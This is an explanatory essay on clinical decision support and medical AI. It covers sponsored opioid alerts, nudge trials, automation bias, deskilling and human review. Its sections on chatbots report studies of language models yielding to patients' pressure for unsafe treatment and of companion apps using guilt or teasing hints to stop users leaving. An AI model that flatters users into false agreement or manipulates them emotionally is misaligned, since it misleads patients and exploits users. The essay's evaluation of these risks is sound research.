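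In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. About $26 million of this was criminal fines and forfeiture, and the rest settled civil claims. Some of the civil claims were unrelated to opioids and concerned how the company had obtained certification for its software. The civil settlement also covered allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts, but no court has ruled on those allegations. An independent body must now approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion uses it.

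Practice Fusion's alerts followed fixed rules about pain scores, so the case is evidence about decision support in general more than about AI. A model that learned whom to prompt could presumably steer doctors the same way with fewer wasted alerts.

### Prompts meant to help

Oncologists often put off asking seriously ill patients what matters to them and what treatment they want. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software could prompt these conversations at nine cancer clinics in one American health system. An algorithm flagged patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received a text message on the morning of a flagged patient's visit, a weekly list of such visits, and a weekly email comparing their record with their colleagues'. Clinics began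 using the prompts in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison.

Clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.4% of visits with flagged patients before the prompts began and at 13.5% afterwards, a more than fourfold increase in the odds. After adjusting for clinic and date, Manz and colleagues estimated that the prompts multiplied the odds by 2.6, so some of the increase probably had other causes.

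Among patients who died, the share who received cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. This result is less certain, because only 24 patients in the comparison group received such treatment, and the difference was not statistically significant among the patients the algorithm flagged. The trial did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

The follow-up trial *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) kept the text messages for everyone and added more nudges for some of its 4,450 patients and their clinicians. Comparing clinicians with their colleagues each week made no difference on its own, and neither did giving patients a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation. Using both raised the share of patients with a recorded conversation from 11.2% to 14.1%, a barely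 significant increase.

Defaults can have a much stronger effect. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) studied referrals to palliative care, which treats the symptoms and distress of serious illness. At some of the 15 clinics in the trial, a referral went ahead unless the clinician objected within 48 hours and gave a reason. At those clinics, 44% of patients completed a palliative care visit, compared with 8% at the other clinics. Clinicians objected for only 31 of 296 patients. Of the other 265, 99 did not agree to a visit, so patients stopped about three times as many referrals as clinicians did. Patients' reported quality of life did not improve, though only 78 completed a follow-up questionnaire at 24 weeks.

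Trials of single programmes may overstate what prompts can do. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of prompts for conversations about treatment goals. On average, the prompts multiplied the odds of a recorded conversation by 3.3, or by 2.2 in the randomised trials. The review rated none of the 16 randomised trials as having a low risk of bias. Some of the recorded conversations may also have been hurried.

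### What separates the two cases?

Purdue and the cancer researchers used much the same method. Both prompted busy clinicians who were about to make a decision, and left them free to ignore the prompts. In the cancer trials, ethics boards also waived the requirement for patients' consent to being studied because they considered the risk minimal.

Openness better distinguishes the cancer prompts from Practice Fusion's opioid alerts. Clinicians in the 2024 trial had trained in these conversations, and four of the 167 invited declined to take part. The researchers published their disappointing results as well as their good ones. The cancer prompts also followed national guidelines, which Practice Fusion's menu contradicted. One useful test is whether the influence would work even if the clinician knew everything about it. An oncologist who learned why she was receiving a text could still think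 it a good reminder. Purdue's in-house doctor seemed worried that the opioid alerts would fail this test, warning that the company could not "look as if we are directing information or therapy".

Good intentions aren't enough, because hospitals also have their own interests. Manz and colleagues suggest that practices paid for performance could use such prompts to deliver better end-of-life care. A practice might therefore gain financially from giving less chemotherapy. But 62% of the patients who answered Takvorian and colleagues' questionnaire said they would go through "everything" for a chance to live longer, and for them less treatment is not clearly a benefit. Unlike a prompt to stop chemotherapy, a prompt to ask about a patient's wishes leaves room for this preference.

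The same techniques could also reduce overdoses. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a planned trial in 181 primary care practices. Some clinicians will see a flag on patients at elevated risk, others will see the flag and have to make an active choice or justify their decision, and the rest will continue as usual. Comparing the first two groups will show how much the pressure to choose or justify adds to the effect of the flag alone.

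### Chatbots that agree too easily

A chatbot can steer a user through sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user believes or wants, even at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* measures this by giving a model the same case twice, once with a neutral question and once with a wrong diagnosis suggested. If the model answers the neutral question correctly but adopts the wrong diagnosis when it is suggested, the suggestion probably changed its answer.

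A doctor may mistake a chatbot's agreement for a second opinion. Suppose she is 60% sure that a patient has pneumonia and asks a chatbot whether she is right. If it would agree in 90% of cases where she was right and 20% where she was wrong, its agreement should make her 87% sure. If it would agree in 95% of cases where she was right and 80% where she was wrong, she should be only 64% sure. The reply could be the same either way, so she can't tell from it how much more confident to be.

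Patients may push harder than doctors do. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested 19 models with simulated emergency patients who pressed for treatment that guidelines advised against. Some models never gave in and others always did. Each model had an average of about 75 encounters (1,425 in total), so even one that never gave in during the test might actually give in up to about 4% of the time. Good scores on medical tests did not reliably predict resistance. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) tested 20 models on 600 dialogues in which a patient kept pressing for five turns. The models frequently moved towards unsafe agreement. Instructions not to be sycophantic helped several of them but did not solve the problem.

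*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) criticises earlier medical tests for relying mostly on single questions, which miss what happens under sustained pressure. But *When helpfulness backfires* found that a single, plainly illogical request could lead models to produce false medical information, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the error.

It is unclear whether larger models are safer. *SycoEval-EM* found no consistent link between a model's size or age and its resistance to pressure. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026), larger models generally resisted better, and recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 gave in only occasionally. That comparison used just ten patient records, with five levels of pressure for each, which is too few to measure precisely how often any model gives in.

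These experiments mostly concern general-purpose models that people may use for health advice, although Joy and Farhan also included medical ones. They measure what a model writes to a simulated patient, and no real patients were treated on that advice, so they can't show whether confident wording changes people's choices. To test that, researchers would have to give doctors or patients the same advice in tentative and confident versions and compare their decisions.

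*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes one way agreement could do harm. A patient afraid that she caught HIV from a door handle asks a chatbot, which discusses the remote possibilities and reassures her. A therapist would try to show her that the fear is mistaken, but the chatbot's reply may reinforce it. This is plausible, but it rests on clinical theory rather than patient outcomes.

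### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides direct evidence of emotional pressure. The researchers used GPT-4o to play users who chatted briefly with six popular apps and then said goodbye. Five companion apps answered with guilt, a teasing hint or another manipulative message 37% of the time, ranging from 13.5% to 59% by app. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did so in none of 200 goodbyes, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. This suggests that companies can avoid this behaviour.

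The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot's reply varied at random.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
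| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages in response to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of users who replied, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Pleading had the weakest effect, but people had only one short chat with an unfamiliar chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on an established relationship, so pleading might work better on someone who has confided in a therapy chatbot for months.

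An extra minute of chat is a change in behaviour rather than an injury. The experiment also used a companion chatbot, so it doesn't show how often therapy chatbots do this or how it affects patients.

### Intent, patients and money

Prosecutors could establish Practice Fusion's intent because its employees had discussed it in emails. According to its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company did not disclose the scheme even after prosecutors had formally requested documents about its client. With a sycophantic chatbot, there may be no such emails to find, because a model can become sycophantic without anyone wanting it to. Developers tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer agreement. Measuring the effect on users is therefore more promising than looking for intent.

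Researchers have measured little of the long-term effect on patients. The prosecutors' figures cover prescriptions but not how many patients became addicted or overdosed. Participants in the goodbye experiment spent at most 25 minutes with the chatbot. A study of lasting harm would have to follow users for months and record their sleep, symptoms and contact with doctors.

None of the sycophancy tests was designed to detect a sponsor's influence on a clinical model. Such influence could be harder to find than an entry on a menu. An outside body can read a sponsored alert before approving it, but a language model writes a new answer each time. If sponsorship caused one extra prescription in every 2,300 cases, a test on 1,000 cases would probably miss it. A tester could run a million simulated cases and expect about 430 extra prescriptions, but would need to compare the results with those from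 a version of the model without the sponsor's influence. Probably only the developer could supply that version.

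## Do clinicians notice when the system is wrong?

A doctor can overrule a clinical AI system only if she realises it may have made a mistake. Automation bias makes her less likely to notice. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning.

### Wrong flags, missing flags and ignored flags

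Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on a wrong output, for example by giving antibiotics to a patient whom the sepsis alert has flagged by mistake. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system flagged nothing, for example when a doctor sees no alert for a confused, shivering patient and moves on to the next bed. Omissions are harder to study in a real hospital because a missing alert, unlike a false one, leaves no record.

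Clinicians also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Five radiology societies warn of both errors in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. A senior radiologist who advised on the study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software, which could have prejudiced them against newer tools.

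Clinicians can follow a wrong alert or dismiss a correct one, and reducing one of these errors can increase the other. If a hospital keeps reminding its doctors that the sepsis alert makes mistakes, they may give fewer needless antibiotics but also dismiss more alerts about real infections.

### Why mistakes get past people

Workload is the most obvious possible cause of automation bias. In the protocol for a trial described below, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) list fatigue among the proposed causes, along with overconfidence in technology, cognitive offloading (letting the tool do the thinking) and diffusion of responsibility, where doctors feel less responsible for checking because the software is also involved. These are plausible, but none of the experiments below varied the clinicians' workload, so they can't show how much it matters.

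The system's errors are also rare, which can make deference reasonable. Suppose software that checks X-rays for pneumonia is wrong on 1 film in 100, a doctor is wrong on 10 in 100, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 films, they will disagree about 108 times, and the doctor will be right in only 9 of those cases, or one in twelve. If she knows nothing else about a case, she should usually defer to the software. But she may then stop looking for the evidence that would identify the nine cases in which the software is wrong.

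A third cause is the authority of the output. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that agreeing with the system can feel safer than having to defend an override. Fluent, confident prose may add to this pressure. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

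Finally, the doctor may have no independent way to check the output, as with the sepsis alert's risk score. People defer more as outputs become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and generative AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues also make people less likely to seek out other available evidence or think carefully about it.

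### What happened when researchers planted errors

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting grades, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did much worse when it was wrong. Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so it doesn't measure how much the wrong ones lowered their accuracy compared with reading alone.

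Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients who were struggling to breathe, and asked for the cause. Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. When they were then shown predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, their accuracy fell to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The biased advice must have led some of them to abandon correct answers.

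A smaller trial in Pakistan tested advice from a language model in the summer of 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

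Blinded graders scored each doctor's reasoning. The average was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors on the three cases that contained them. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each affected case. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done with no advice. It was also small and perhaps incomplete, since its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrolment of 50.

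Other experiments had similar results. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline. Correct advice made a right decision about ten times as likely (presumably in odds), so the participants who did badly with wrong advice had good reason to follow the software's advice in general.

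### Did experience protect anyone?

Experience helped the mammogram readers, though not enough. It seemed to help more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (artery bulges that can burst), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. The table shows how often readers in each experiment were right. "Clear" means they gave the scan the lowest suspicion rating.

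| Readers' experience | Mammograms correct, right suggestion | Mammograms correct, wrong suggestion | Scans rated clear, no AI | Scans rated clear, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups read mammograms about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right and when they had no AI, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on these cases would not find out which of them depended on the AI.

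The most experienced aneurysm readers rated the same number of scans clear with the false findings as without them. But there were only 30 readings in each condition, so a fall of 10 or 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Aneurysm markings are also easier to check than mammogram grades. A reader who suspects that a marking is wrong can follow the artery through the scan, while the choice between adjacent mammogram grades is partly a matter of judgement. Experience may protect best where the clinician can check the output against something else.

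### Did training or explanations?

All the doctors in the Pakistan trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically, but flawed advice still misled many of them. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations by highlighting areas on the X-ray for some of the clinicians who received biased predictions. With the explanation, accuracy was 63.9%, about two points higher than with the biased prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers concluded that clinicians may be unable to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

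Explanations also added little when the AI was mostly helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the image the prediction was based on. The gain from highlighting was too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so better explanations might still do more.

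This kind of explanation may help so little because it comes from the same system as the prediction. A highlighted patch of lung shows the doctor which area the software used, but she still has to work out whether the patch contains pneumonia. Explanations can also make a wrong answer look better supported, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase users' trust in incorrect recommendations.

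An outside second opinion did better in Qazi and colleagues' follow-up to the Pakistan experiment, published in June 2026 as the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

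That is encouraging, but the traffic light would probably work less well on real errors than on planted ones. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's answers, so other models had a good chance of spotting the change. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may well make it too, and the light would then be green. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

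### Do doctors lose the skill they need?

A clinician can check the software only if she can still do the job herself. Deskilling means losing that ability by relying on a system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

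Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to mark possible polyps in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

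After the AI was introduced, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without it fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was better than their unaided rate at the time but no better than before the AI was introduced.

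The fall may have had other causes, because the study had no comparison group of clinics that continued without AI over the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection.

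The patients were also younger. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and in this study adenomas were found in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and still found a similar fall in adenoma detection. But they adjusted crudely, dividing patients only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

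Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, about 12 points. If its autumn rate was high by chance, it would have fallen in winter with or without AI.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose much in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. An experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń's team cites, found that endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for the markings might search less thoroughly when AI was off. She could presumably correct that habit much faster than she could relearn a skill, if someone pointed it out.

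In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a kinder interpretation. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as examining the bowel's blind spots. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool fails. If this happened in Poland, something else should have improved, but there is little sign in the study that it did. The number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed, and these adenomas matter most for preventing cancer. In their reply, the Polish researchers called the study hypothesis-generating.

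A Norwegian trial has since tested part of the hypothesis. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after the clinics removed it. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% after its removal, but the difference between 31.9% and 36.3% was not statistically significant.

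Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also doesn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, which would fit the steady number of advanced ones, a similar lapse in Norway wouldn't have shown up. The result for experienced doctors is fairly informative, since its confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate. The result for beginners is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

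Beginners may face a different risk, that they never learn a skill the software has always supplied. The little direct evidence on colonoscopy so far suggests the opposite. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared endoscopists who had trained with and without AI, and found that those who had trained with it did better in their later examinations. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

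### From planted errors to the ward

Experiments on automation bias include far more wrong suggestions than any hospital would tolerate. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the trials that used ChatGPT altered half the recommendations. Estimates of harm depend on this error rate. The very experienced mammogram readers would be about 71% accurate overall if 30% of suggestions were wrong, 11 points lower than if every suggestion were right. If 1% were wrong, they would lose only about 0.4 of a point. Both figures assume that the error rate doesn't change how accurate the readers are when a suggestion is right or when it is wrong.

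That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Doctors who see a mistake in every third case have good reason to become suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. But nobody gets hurt in a written case, and doctors may check more carefully with a real patient. They can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague.

Evidence from real care is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, clinicians accepted the mistake in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. This was a much better record than the mammogram readers had. The clinicians could check the trace themselves,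 and doctors learn to read it. Still, a quarter is a high share because the treatment can cause serious bleeding.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, looked for automation bias in real consultations. Researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment, and did hardly better than chance. The doctors evidently weren't copying the assessment wholesale, but the notes would look much the same if they had ignored it even when it was right.

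Override rates have the same limitation. Hospitals can easily count overrides from their records, but the rate measures only how often clinicians disagreed with the software. Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 sepsis flags, of which 100 are for patients who have sepsis.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that doctors override | 900 | 900 |
| Overrides where the patient had sepsis | 10 | 90 |
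| Flags that doctors act on | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, patients who had sepsis | 90 | 10 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, but doctors at Hospital A are very good at telling real flags from false ones, while those at Hospital B do no better than chance. An override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors are ignoring good advice or following advice blindly. The 31 objections to 296 default palliative care referrals, and the Utah reviewers' 91% agreement with Doctronic's software, are just as hard to interpret without knowing which decisions were right. Override rates also exclude errors of omission, because a doctor can't override a flag that never appeared.

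To fill in the rest of the table, a hospital would have to find out which patients had sepsis, including a sample of those the software never flagged. This is hard because if a doctor acts on a correct flag and gives antibiotics early, the patient may recover before the diagnosis is clear. Her record will then look much like that of someone who never had sepsis.

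## Does keeping a clinician in the decision improve results?

A hospital that knew which of its doctors' overrides were right could work out whether their review reduces errors. Suppose the system errs at rate *e*. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a clinician reviewing its outputs corrects 60% of the errors but wrongly overturns 4% of the correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 30 of the system's 50 errors but introduces 38 new ones, so the final error rate is 5.8%, compared with 5% without review. If she wrongly overturned only 1% of correct outputs, the rate would fall to about 3%.

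Review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that she makes wrong. This condition is harder to meet as the system improves, because she has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to make wrong. In the table, *d* is fixed at 60%.

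| System's error rate | After review, if *f* = 4% | After review, if *f* = 1% | Review helps only if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.2% | 8.8% | 15% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

A reviewer with *f* = 4% nearly halves the errors of a poor system and more than quadruples those of a very good one.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every error equal weight. Suppose the retinal screener's errors are all missed disease and the reviewer's are all needless referrals. In the first example, the reviewer would then prevent 30 misses but cause 38 unnecessary specialist visits. Most patients would probably accept that, even though total errors would rise.

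It also treats *d* as fixed, but *d* depends on whether the reviewer and the system find the same cases hard. If both struggle with blurred photographs, she will miss many of the system's errors however careful she is. But analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which people and AI made systematically different errors, so each could compensate for the other. That research used written cases and combined the opinions of people and AI, rather than giving one doctor a veto.

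A doctor who overrides the AI more often will usually correct more of its errors and also replace more of its correct outputs with wrong ones, so *d* and *f* tend to rise and fall together.

### Does the clinician improve on the software?

Most studies of clinicians and AI test whether the software improves on a clinician working alone, but to evaluate human review, researchers have to compare its results with those of the software alone.

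*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and found positive results in 121. This is weak evidence for human review. Some of the positive results concerned speed or staff acceptance, and the measures varied too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported the AI's performance alone. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured patients' clinical outcomes.

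Another analysis covers 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. The figures below are second-hand, from *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece by a hospital consultant. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. That result is better than it may seem, because if the clinician, the AI and the team were equally good, the team would come first only about a third of the time. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which attributes the analysis to Liu and colleagues, adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

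*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and other fields. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems. On average, the human-AI teams did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

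The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One experiment found both effects with an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so leaving the decision to them was four points less accurate than using the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

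These findings are about AI from several years ago, and many of the participants were students or online workers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same studies and argues that their designs paid too little attention to human learning, so participants may have had little chance to improve. This objection is fair because doctors can't learn to make fewer wrong overrides if they never find out which ones were wrong, but many hospitals don't give them that feedback either.

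Newer research on language models hasn't settled whether keeping a clinician in the decision improves results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone, and calls the evidence preliminary.

### Fewer readers of mammograms

The best large-scale evidence comes from Sweden, where the MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains.

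Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which appear after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These matter more to patients than a diagnostic score does, because screening might have caught many of them earlier.

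| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer with AI-supported screening to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it only just did. The improvement in detection was statistically significant. An earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

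MASAI is therefore good evidence that a screening programme can do without many of its second readers. It can't show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the software, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. This analysis also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

The arithmetic suggests why concentrating radiologists on particular cases might help. Suppose the earlier system, which makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, can identify 200 doubtful cases containing 40 of those errors. If a reviewer with *d* = 60% and *f* = 4% checks only those 200, she corrects 24 errors and adds about six. The final error rate is 3.2%, compared with 5.8% if she checks everything.

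Sending doubtful cases to a clinician works only if she judges them well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test outside medicine in which people answered 122 questions that an AI was unsure about. Seeing the AI's two likeliest answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions where its first choice was right. On the 76 questions where its first choice was wrong, the gain was only five points and could have been chance. A hospital that sends doctors its hardest cases might do better to withhold the software's answer until the doctors have given their own.

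### Better notes, similar recoveries

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The tool reviewed officers' notes as they typed and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one, but officers could ignore it.

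Independent doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high. But the rate of treatment failure within 14 days was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the estimate favoured AI, though not significantly. Agweyu and colleagues put the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

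Several things could explain why better diagnoses did not lead to clearly better outcomes. Only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure without AI, so the tool had little room to improve outcomes, and the researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect only a halving of that rate. The officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

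The officers' response to red alerts may be another reason. The expert panel examined 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases.

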